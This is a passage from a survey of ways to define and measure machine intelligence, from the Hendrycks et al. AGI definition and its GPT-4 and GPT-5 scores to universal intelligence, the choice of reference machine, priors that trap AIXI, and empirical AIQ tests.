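Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually take humans as the standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well on together. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and full marks on all of them means AGI. The team applied the definition to two OpenAI models, both since superseded:

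| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The list leaves out some human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a fuller set of 16 abilities, which includes smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately omit physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

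Chollet had advised against part of this approach because he thought psychologists' lists of abilities were too disputed, and perhaps too human-centred, to be a strict template for testing machines. He also wanted to exclude acquired abilities such as reading and writing, since a system that learns efficiently should be able to pick them up. So even people who agree on a human standard can choose very different tasks.

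OpenAI's charter refers to work instead of mental abilities, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can be extremely profitable without being generally intelligent.

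### What a forecaster gains

Nobody could check a prediction that an AI will overtake humans on the universal intelligence score by 2030, because the score is uncomputable and the prediction doesn't name a reference machine. It would be possible to check whether some AI gets 100% on the ten abilities by then. Hendrycks and colleagues made a forecast of this kind in October 2025, when they called a score of 100% unlikely within the next year. Anyone can assess it by testing the systems that existed a year later.

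A system gets 100% only if it has full marks on every ability, so changing the weights can't affect whether it has reached AGI, as long as each ability keeps some weight. It also can't put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well on all ten abilities. But it can greatly change how far away AGI seems. If storing long-term memories counted for 40% and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 38%. The method of combining the scores matters too, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of methods. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get 0, because it scored 0 on storing memories.

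*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging claims about AGI, rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition highly for specifying whom the AI has to match. By that standard, a claim that the 2025 systems were AGI fails. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether an AI may rely on a person to prompt it at each stage. They also leave some of the grading to judgement, so two forecasters should agree on an examiner before they bet.

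The economic definition is not yet precise enough to test. If AI outperformed humans in 60% of occupations, but those occupations earned only 40% of all wages, it would do "most" valuable work if we count occupations but not if we count wages. The profit test is the easiest to check, since accountants can do it, but it is the weakest measure of intelligence.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

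Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They found that language models' scores on ARC were a poor guide to which models people preferred, or to how well the models did practical tasks. They propose measuring generality, which they define as expected performance on a task drawn from a distribution Q:

E_G(M) = the average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q.

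Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't require a hidden quality called intelligence that explains success, or a permanent list of tasks that represents it. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo.

But that failure lowers the robot's score only if Q includes polo. The formula has the same structure as Goertzel's, with Q in place of the weights on environments and goals, so somebody still has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, which leaves open what it should represent. They also argue that testing a model on 100 independently drawn tasks instead of one makes the estimate of the average over Q about ten times as accurate, but this gives no evidence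 about whether Q was a sensible choice.

They recognise that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure, which is higher the more tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. Under this measure as written, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, even though it is more capable. The second measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of capability.

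### Objections to a human-centred scope

A human standard brings back the problem that Legg and Hutter hoped to escape, because different cultures value different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They recommend publishing a system's results on each ability as well as the total, so that readers who value memory more than speed can recalculate the total with their own weights. This lets people see how much their disagreement affects the result, but it doesn't settle whose values are right or account for abilities that nobody tested.

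A human standard may also miss abilities that humans lack. Chollet himself mentions octopus camouflage, which people rarely regard as intelligent although it is complex and adaptable. Ordinary tests can underrate humans too. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose disability would have put him at a disadvantage on a conventional intelligence test because he could answer only slowly and in a limited form. Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid such gaps by not tying their measure to any species.

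Chollet replies that very different forms of intelligence may well exist and be valuable, but that we can't yet define a suitable range of tasks for them. This is a good reason to start with human tasks, but not to treat the results as a complete ranking. The limitation becomes more serious as AI improves, because two systems that both get 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test are tied even if one is far better than any human at something the test leaves out.

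The tasks that matter to people also change. Since 1900, for example, writing software has become important and shoeing horses has become rare. Dhar and colleagues see an advantage in being able to add new tasks to Q as they arise, because a fixed benchmark loses its value once systems have mastered it. But if Q changes between two tests, a higher score may mean that the system improved or that the tasks got easier. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people don't buy the same things every year. They publish the basket of goods they used and compare prices for the same basket. A forecaster can likewise name a dated version of the tasks, though this sometimes means settling a bet on tasks that no longer matter much.

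Finally, using a human standard to call humans general seems circular, because intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence and then build their test from human abilities. This is harmless in a definition of human-level AI. The metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar in France. People could still use the bar to measure a table, but the bar was a metre long by definition, so its length was not a discovery about it. Similarly, a perfect score would show that a machine matches a well-educated adult on the listed abilities, but not that either of them is general in any wider sense. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have publicly disagreed on that wider question.

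## Whether any reference machine is privileged

Hibbard, Leike and Hutter proved their results with machines that nobody would choose for an honest test. Their proofs would matter little if there were a natural choice of universal machine that everyone could use. But the theory of program length gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, so any reason has to come from outside the theory.

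### Small machines and small languages

Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the number of states and symbols a reference machine can have, which would make it too small to have the rules of chess built in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions the stricter option of picking the universal machine with the fewest states.

Which universal machine is smallest depends on how we choose to measure size, because designers can trade states for symbols. Researchers have found a universal machine with 2 states and 18 symbols and another with 15 states and 2 symbols. The first is smaller if we count only states. If we multiply states by symbols, the second is smaller, because its product is 30 rather than 36.

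Others start from a very small programming language, such as binary lambda calculus, which writes Alonzo Church's notation for functions in 0s and 1s. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) used BF, which has only eight symbols. They wanted random programs to be easy to generate, and every string of BF symbols counts as a valid program.

"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses a modified version of the small programming language BF as its reference machine. BF has no randomness, so Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They also made the first symbol a program outputs the reward and the next one the observation. These decisions affect which environments have short programs, and so does BF itself. BF can change a number only by adding or subtracting 1, so a program that needs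 the number 50 tends to be longer than one that needs 2. A language with built-in numbers, which Hibbard preferred, would reduce that difference but would need more symbols. A small language limits how much bias a designer can hide in it, but it still favours some simple environments over others.

### Machines that imitate one another

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to use the machines themselves to determine which of them are natural. He started with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses, for which the machine almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. He then defined a "bad" machine that prints the whole string if its program is "0" and, if the program starts with "1", runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. A random program has a chance of about 2^(−1,000,000) of producing the string on the ordinary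 machine, but at least 1/2 on the bad one.

The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to imitate.

To turn this into a measure, he imagines a random walk from machine to machine. Feeding a machine one bit in effect turns it into another machine. For example, once the bad machine has read a "1", it behaves exactly like the ordinary machine from then on. At each step, the walk can move to the machine that the current one would become after a 0 or to the one it would become after a 1. At least one of these is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides between them. Otherwise, the walk moves to the universal one.

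The hope was that, in the long run, the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine. Mathematicians call these shares a stationary distribution. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk always moved from the bad one to the ordinary one but went back only one time in a thousand. Wherever it started, it would spend about 99.9% of its time at the ordinary machine. If such shares existed for all universal machines, we could use them to average each string's probability over the machines, without having to choose one.

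Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an endless chain of machines. The nth machine reads n bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0 and into the next machine in the chain otherwise. Every machine in the chain is universal, because the right number of 0s always leads to the ordinary machine. But leaving the chain becomes less likely at each stage, and the chance of never leaving it is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 29%.

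Each time the walk visits the first machine in the chain, it has a 29% chance of never returning. It therefore eventually stops coming back, and the share of time it spends at any given machine shrinks to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does settle down on some smaller collections of machines. In Müller's example, every machine turns back into the same base machine whenever a particular "reset" string appears in its input. If the reset string is 10 bits long, the walk spends at least 1/1,024 of its time at the base machine. But the resulting weights depend on which base machine and reset string someone chooses.

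Müller also explains why no collection of machines can be the single natural one. If the walk settles on a collection, it also settles on the collection made by swapping the 0s and 1s in everything those machines print, but 01000 then has the probability that 10111 had. The same is true of any other renaming of the outputs that a computer could carry out. For instance, a description of a box of gas could list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and neither order is the correct one.

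Swapping 0s and 1s seems harmless, because a very short program can undo it. But another renaming swaps a row of a million zeros with Müller's million coin tosses, which makes the random string simple and the row of zeros complex. We would like to reject this renaming because it is complicated, but we need a reference machine to measure how complicated it is. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He proves this for his own method and gives a strong argument, but not a proof, for all others.

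### Short interpreters in both directions

A more modest approach starts with a machine that seems reasonable and accepts only machines close to it. Hutter suggested that the chosen machine should have a short interpreter on the reasonable one. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring the reverse, that the reasonable machine have a short interpreter on the chosen one. A machine that gives very short programs to very complicated environments would fail Hutter's condition, because the reasonable machine would need a long interpreter to imitate it.

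Leike and Hutter worked out upper limits on the interpreter lengths for the machines behind their two bad priors:

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

U is the ordinary machine, and K(U) is the length of U's shortest description of itself. The agent's lifetime is m steps, π is the policy that the dogmatic prior enforces, and ε is the expected reward below which AIXI may abandon that policy.

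The second column makes the indifference prior look suspicious. If the agent lives for a million steps, running an ordinary program on the prior's reference machine takes a million extra bits, so any sensible limit on extra bits would exclude that machine.

The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. Ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits if ε is 0.01, and 20 if ε is one in a million. The interpreter in the other direction is also short when the policy is simple, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. A machine that makes AIXI sit idle could therefore have short interpreters in both directions.

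The same calculation works for the prior that gives 0.999 of the weight to two buttons and 0.001 to the ordinary mixture. An interpreter of b bits preserves 2^(−b) of the weight. To preserve 0.001, b must be −log₂ 0.001 ≈ 9.97, so ordinary programs need only about 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs a description of the two buttons and a rule for when to use them, which would take a few lines of code.

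Requiring short interpreters in both directions is not enough to exclude a machine rigged to favour one environment. Kolmogorov expected interpreters between "reasonable" machines to take hundreds of bits. If he was right, a limit on interpreter length loose enough to admit two reasonable machines would also admit the rigged one. A stricter limit would not solve the problem, because even a one-bit interpreter lets a designer move half of the weight to a favourite environment.

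Leike and Hutter also object that the condition measures distance from a machine someone has already accepted as reasonable, so it "just pushes the choice" back to that machine.

### Treating reward and punishment alike

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties of a universal Turing machine are desirable. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) offer symmetry as one answer. They allow negative rewards, so an agent's total reward in an environment lies between −1 and 1. Every environment then has a mirror image, which is identical except that rewards and punishments are swapped. A machine is symmetric if it gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image.

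Suppose an agent that presses the left button at every step earns 0.6 in some environment. It earns −0.6 in the mirror image, where every reward has the opposite sign. On a symmetric machine the two environments have equal weight, so the results cancel. Alexander and Hutter prove that every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on such a machine. Making an agent mistake rewards for punishments, and vice versa, reverses the sign of its score.

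Symmetric machines are easy to make. Alexander and Hutter require each program to begin with a bit that specifies whether to reverse the rewards, and they prove that this makes any ordinary universal machine symmetric, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Legg and Veness had already used the same technique so that agents that act at random score zero.

The symmetry condition removes some bias. On Hibbard's chess machine, Deep Blue scored about as high as any agent can. If we make that machine symmetric, half of the weight on chess goes to a version that rewards losing. Deep Blue tries to win in both versions, so it scores 0 overall, the same as an agent that moves at random. A program that played a series of games and worked out from the first result whether winning or losing was rewarded would do very well.

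Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image determine almost the whole score. If that environment is chess, a program still needs to be good only at chess to score well. The extra bit at the start of each program also barely changes interpreter lengths, so a machine could be symmetric, have short interpreters in both directions and still be rigged to favour one task. Alexander and Hutter don't think dependence on the machine has to be a defect, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess is easy to program.

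They also leave readers to prove that any universal machine can be modified so that relabelling the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. On such a machine, the environment that rewards "up" and the one that rewards "down" have equal weight. An agent that always goes up therefore ties with one that always goes down, and switching to another machine of this kind can't put either ahead.

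Adding symmetries until only one machine is left does not produce a useful score. The machine behind the indifference prior has even more symmetry, because relabelling two actions separately at each step makes no difference to it, and all agents tie on that machine. A designer has to stop adding symmetries before the score becomes useless, and where to stop depends on which differences between environments the designer thinks should count.

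Under symmetry, an agent that seeks out punishment very skilfully has a large negative score, and the choice of machine doesn't settle whether that agent is intelligent. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who answers every question in a true-or-false test wrongly, which takes as much knowledge as answering them all correctly. We could ignore the minus sign and call the agent intelligent. They regard the score as valid either way, as a measure of performance if the sign is kept and of the ability to push rewards to an extreme if it is ignored.

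### Simplicity relative to what an observer knows

Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to what a learner already knows, and ask which predictors are accessible to a particular observer. Even compressed, the text of *Hamlet* takes hundreds of thousands of bits to write out, but someone who owns a copy can refer to it in about 100 bits with the words "Text of Hamlet". How accessible information is therefore depends on what the observer already has.

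Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine U with two inputs, a program and q, where q holds all the observer's existing information. For an AI system with an internet connection, q might be a snapshot of its disks and of the web. A program can look things up in q, so a short program can load and run a large piece of software. Solomonoff induction from this vantage point, written M^q, gives more weight to shorter programs as usual, but a program's length includes only the bits that the observer would have to add to q.

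This makes the choice of U less important. If the observer has a more suitable machine, q can contain an interpreter for it, and a program needs only enough extra bits to locate the interpreter.

Their main result, Theorem 3, compares M^q with any rival predictor. It measures the log loss in bits, so a predictor loses 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. Let p be the rival's code, x the data, and L a predictor's total loss. Then

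L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

The left-hand side is the regret, or how much more M^q lost than the rival did. The constant c depends only on U. MI^q(p : x) is the information about the data that the rival's code adds to what the observer already has. It is defined as the amount by which the universal predictor's loss would fall if it were given p as well as q.

The core of the proof is a comparison with a universal predictor that can read the rival's code. For that predictor, a program that copies the rival is very short, so the predictor loses at most c bits more than the rival. M^q can't read the code, which by definition adds MI^q(p : x) bits to its loss. M^q therefore loses at most c + MI^q(p : x) bits more than the rival.

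For example, suppose the data are 1,000 fair coin tosses. M^q can't do much better than give each side a probability of 1/2, so it loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code happens to contain the first 200 results loses only 800. The theorem allows this lead because the rival's code contains 200 bits of information about the data. Suppose another rival has a million bits of code unrelated to the tosses. The usual guarantee for Solomonoff induction would let it lead by up to about a million bits, which is no guarantee over 1,000 tosses, whereas Theorem 3 limits its lead to c.

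A second theorem limits anyone's ability to design a better predictor than M^q. If a design procedure takes r bits to describe from the observer's vantage point, the predictor it produces can be expected to contain at most about r bits of extra information about the data, even if the procedure uses random numbers. So an engineer who starts with the same information as M^q can't expect to build a much better predictor, provided that engineers, like other physical systems, can do only what a computer could.

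M^q is also inaccessible, because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg sets out the underlying problem, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the next bit to which it assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal, so no computable predictor can match all the others. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and present M^q as an ideal for learners with unlimited computing power.

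### What Theorem 3 leaves open

The theorem depends on the log loss, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a case in which it fails when the loss is the number of mistakes. Suppose a predictor based on M^q has to guess each bit as 0 or 1, and an adversary always makes the bit the opposite of the guess. After 1,000 bits the predictor has made 1,000 mistakes. At least one of the rivals "always 0" and "always 1" has made at most 500, although neither contains any real information about the data. M^q does well by the log loss on the same sequence because its probabilities stay close to 1/2, and the log loss doesn't penalise it much for being slightly on the wrong side every time. No computer could generate this sequence, so the limit on mistakes for computable sequences still holds. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a similar theorem exists for other kinds of loss, but they haven't proved one.

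A more serious limitation for a measure of intelligence is that the theorem concerns only prediction. It compares two predictors on the same data, but agents that act differently see different data. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can predict the results of its own actions very well, and so have tiny regret as a predictor, while earning only a small part of the available reward.

Adding background information doesn't remove this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that we can build a finite q into the machine, which makes M^q ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. Leike and Hutter's results cover every universal machine, including this one. Theorem 3 doesn't rule out a vantage point that makes AIXI dogmatic.

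The standard is also relative to an observer. This is reasonable for a learner, which can only use the information it has. But using M^q to weight the environments in an intelligence score would require deciding whose information to use. An examiner who has the rules of chess on file can describe the game in far fewer bits than one who doesn't, so chess would count for far more in the first examiner's score. The score would favour agents that are good at whatever the examiner already knows about.

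Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a minimal shared machine and keep their own information in q. They call this machine a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This agreement would let laboratories compare results, but another group could reasonably agree on a different machine.

Two observers with the same information can use it differently. Suppose both have a record of a thousand 0s. One treats it as the start of the sequence to be predicted, and becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. The other treats it as background for a new sequence, and still gives a substantial probability to 1. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the first approach is better for minimising total loss over a lifetime, while the second gives a separate guarantee for each new task.

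### Physics and evolution as the source of the bias

Physics might single out a reference machine even if mathematics alone can't. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it. A device's starting weight falls exponentially with its volume, much as a program's weight falls with its length.

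The proposal is attractive because humans, octopuses and any aliens all live under the same physical laws. A measure based on those laws would not favour one species' language or culture, which is much of what Legg and Hutter wanted.

Özkural's approach still involves several choices. Özkural also proposes six alternatives to volume, based on the energy a device uses or on energy multiplied by time, and some include the cost of building the device. These alternatives could rank two messages differently from volume if one message needs a small device that uses a lot of energy and the other needs a large device that uses little. The formula also has a parameter, λ, that sets how quickly the weight falls as volume grows. If two devices have volumes of 10 and 20 units, the smaller one counts about 22,000 times as much when λ is 1, but only 2.7 times as much when λ is 0.1. Özkural calls 1 the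 unbiased choice, but adds that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons.

According to Özkural, Ray Solomonoff once found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary for solving hard problems. Özkural proposes storing that information in a separate memory bank. The memory bank resembles q and makes the standard depend on an observer again.

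Ebtekar and colleagues use physics and evolution to explain where learners' biases come from. On their account, chemistry supplied the original bias towards simple functions, so nobody had to choose it. Natural selection then kept the useful functions, so each generation had a richer starting point than the last, and education and libraries have enriched ours further.

This may well be how we came to prefer simple patterns. But the argument relies on a fact about one world, which we know only through the kind of inference whose bias is in question. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same objection against researchers who defend a preference for simplicity by pointing to its success on real data. Ebtekar and colleagues base their own case on Theorem 3, which holds whatever the data are.

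Özkural's argument appeals to one world, ours. This is a particular problem for the universal intelligence score, which covers every computable environment, including those with physics nothing like ours. In some of them, devices that are small and common here would be large and rare, and a scientist living there could use the same argument to defend a different reference machine.

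## How much the choice of machine has mattered in tests

Without a privileged reference machine, it matters how much universal intelligence scores vary with the choice among ordinary ones. To find out, researchers have to run experiments and estimate the scores.

### Ten thousand random programs

Legg and Veness estimated the score by sampling. They generated BF programs at random, one symbol at a time, until the symbol that ends a program came up. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to find the shortest program for each. That search takes a lot of computation. The C-test, an earlier test that did carry it out, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to determine the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

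Each program served as an environment. At every step it read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They defined an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) as its average reward per step across all the programs.

They tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and usually picks the one with the highest average, ignoring what it observes. Three agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also credits the earlier actions that led to a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. The most advanced agent, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation of AIXI that simulates many possible futures before it acts.

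The main test used a version of BF with five symbols on its tape. It ran 10,000 programs for each agent except MC-AIXI, which had fewer because it is much slower to run. After 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random scored 0, and Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI scored progressively higher. In shorter runs only MC-AIXI changed places, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

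Legg and Veness then altered the machine by using 2, 10 and 20 symbols, making the observations larger, and swapping the order in which programs output the reward and the observation. They reported that the results were qualitatively the same. BF was the first and only language they had tried, which gave them hope that it wasn't a lucky choice, but they called their result one data point.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of these agents are improved versions of one another, so they would probably keep their order on most machines. The altered machines all ran BF too, so they shared most of whatever bias it has.

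### A reproduction in which the order changed

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher at the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the test with new samples of programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives the differences between the new scores and the original ones on the five-symbol machine:

| Agent | Difference after 1,000 steps | Difference after 100,000 steps |
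|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 | −4.3 |

The margins of error are about 0.6 or 0.7 points for the first four agents and 1.8 for MC-AIXI. The agents ranked in the same order as before by their best scores. MC-AIXI's scores differed most, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it.

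When Vadinský ran the agents with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, their ranking changed from the original. Every agent except Freq did worse as the number of symbols rose, and MC-AIXI's scores fell especially sharply. Larger observations had little effect, although MC-AIXI again changed rank. The full study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings.

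The number of symbols also determines how many actions an agent can choose from, so an agent on the 20-symbol machine has ten times as many actions to try as on the 2-symbol one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, changing the machine changes only the weights, and the agent's possible actions stay the same. These results therefore don't prove that ordinary machines rank agents differently by intelligence.

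Vadinský suggests another explanation, that the agents' settings were too closely tuned to five symbols. He ran 840 configurations of MC-AIXI on the five-symbol machine for 100,000 steps each. One group of configurations averaged about 27 points and another about 52. Since different settings of the same agent can produce a gap of about 25 points, a change in the ranking of different agents may be due more to how they were tuned than to the machine.

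### What the random programs contained

In *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (2018), Vadinský examined 200,000 sampled programs for the five-symbol machine. In about 17% of them, the reward was always random, so no agent could do better than any other. In about 34%, the reward depended on the agent's action in a trivial way. For example, a program might return the latest action as the reward, so the agent only had to find out which of five actions gave the highest reward. At most about half of the programs contained an action that set off a longer process, and these might test more complicated behaviour.

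The choice of BF partly explains these proportions, because returning the action as the reward takes only two instructions, "read" and "write", so programs like this come up often. A language that made other simple games equally short would produce a different mixture.

Vadinský then removed redundant code from the programs and screened out many of those with random rewards, which reduced their share from 17% to 4%. The screening raised the average score by 8.7 points after 100,000 steps. Much of this increase is probably a change of scale. Programs with random rewards add nothing to an agent's average, so an agent that scores 50 when they make up 17% of the sample would score about 58 when they make up 4%, if it does equally well on the rest. Such a change raises every score in proportion and doesn't change the ranking, but two laboratories that filtered the programs differently could report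 scores of 50 and 58 for the same agent.

Simple environments may also hide differences between agents. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two deep-learning agents with Q-learning on the filtered five-symbol machine. The deep-learning agents scored lower at first, but with enough training all three reached similar top scores. This could mean that they are about equally capable, or that the test contains too few problems on which the more sophisticated methods could score higher. Vadinský had already suggested in 2018 that the test might not be complex enough, because the differences between agents were small. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) has since extended the tests to another deep-learning method.

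### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) worried about wasted environments before anyone had run the AIQ test. They wanted a test that could measure a child, an ape or a robot, however fast or slow. It would be an "anytime" test, which the examiner could stop early for a rough score or continue for a more accurate one.

A short test can't run thousands of random programs to average out the useless ones, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe restrict which environments it can use. An environment must be discriminative, meaning that different agents can get different results in it. It must react immediately, because an examiner with twenty minutes can't observe a reward that comes a million steps after the action. It must also be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0.

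They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, and let the difficulty adjust to the examinee. An examiner would learn little about a very capable agent from a fixed test made up mostly of simple environments, or about a weak agent from one made up of hard environments.

In a class of environments that Hernández-Orallo designed for such tests, no sequence of actions can leave the agent stuck in a "heaven" or a "hell", where its later actions make no difference to whether it is rewarded. Users of the class call this property reward-sensitivity. It excludes Leike and Hutter's two-button environment, but it doesn't stop a designer from giving most of the weight to some other favourite environment, such as an endless series of chess games. It also excludes irreversible mistakes, which happen in real life, so an agent that was careless about them would lose nothing in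 this test.

The conditions don't determine how much weight each remaining environment gets. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that their test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, but Müller's work suggests that there is no mathematical way to identify such a machine.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive difficulty, to 20 people and to Q-learning. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

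Each test had seven environments with three to nine connected cells, and lasted 350 steps in total. At each step, the player moved to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around the same cells, repeating a random pattern of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player could see all the cells but had to work out which character was which, and then predict where Good would go. The screen showed the characters as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given people an advantage.

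People earned an average reward of 0.237 per step and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the published statistics, the true difference probably lies between a human lead of about 0.05 and a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. A big human advantage in these environments is therefore unlikely, but the study was too small to show that the two are equal.

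Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave Q-learning an advantage by first trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and keeping the best. Q-learning also started each environment afresh, whereas people may have carried over habits from the previous one.

Even so, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, concluded that their test was probably not general enough. They suspected that the universal prior was the cause, because it gives most of the weight to very simple patterns and little to environments with rich interaction. Several of them proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution in response. Legg and Veness also blamed the environments, since algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns.

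But the experiment only loosely imitated the universal prior. Simple random procedures, not a universal machine, generated the cells, their connections and the pattern of moves. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each pattern's complexity with a compression program, but only to analyse the results. Higher complexity went with lower rewards, more consistently for Q-learning (a correlation of −0.44) than for people (−0.26). The difference might mean that people would outperform Q-learning in more complex environments, although the participants found some of the hardest patterns very difficult. It might also mean only that people vary more than copies of one algorithm do.

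The experiment discredits the use of this test as a single scale for people and machines. It should do little to change the intuition that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. That intuition rests on everything else people can do, such as learning a language or planning a journey, and a game with nine cells has little bearing on it.

If researchers keep changing the environments until people win, they build the human lead into the test, and it is no longer a finding. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues admit that "any single choice implies a certain bias". A safer approach would be to justify the new environments with a reason that doesn't depend on who wins, such as the importance of social life, and to choose them before testing anyone.

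### Bad priors in agents that can run

The choice of machine can also matter inside an agent. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap any Bayesian agent, not only AIXI, if the designer can freely reweight the prior. In a Markov decision process, such a prior can keep the agent in any loop that yields some reward on average. An experimenter could therefore reproduce this failure with an agent that runs on an ordinary computer.

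*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a suitable setting and provides open-source software for it. The agent moves around a square grid, losing 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Some tiles contain dispensers, which look like empty tiles but give 100 points with a fixed probability at each step. The best long-run policy is to find the dispenser that gives points most often and stay there.

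Suppose one dispenser gives 100 points on 20% of steps and another gives 100 points on 80%. An agent at the first averages 20 points a step and could average 80 at the second. If it knows where the second dispenser is, it will still stay if it believes there is more than a 75% chance that leaving means earning nothing forever, even if we ignore the time spent walking. At 75%, leaving has an expected value of a quarter of 80 points a step, the same 20 it gets by staying. An experiment could measure how strong this belief must be to keep the agent at the first dispenser when it would also have to search for the better one.

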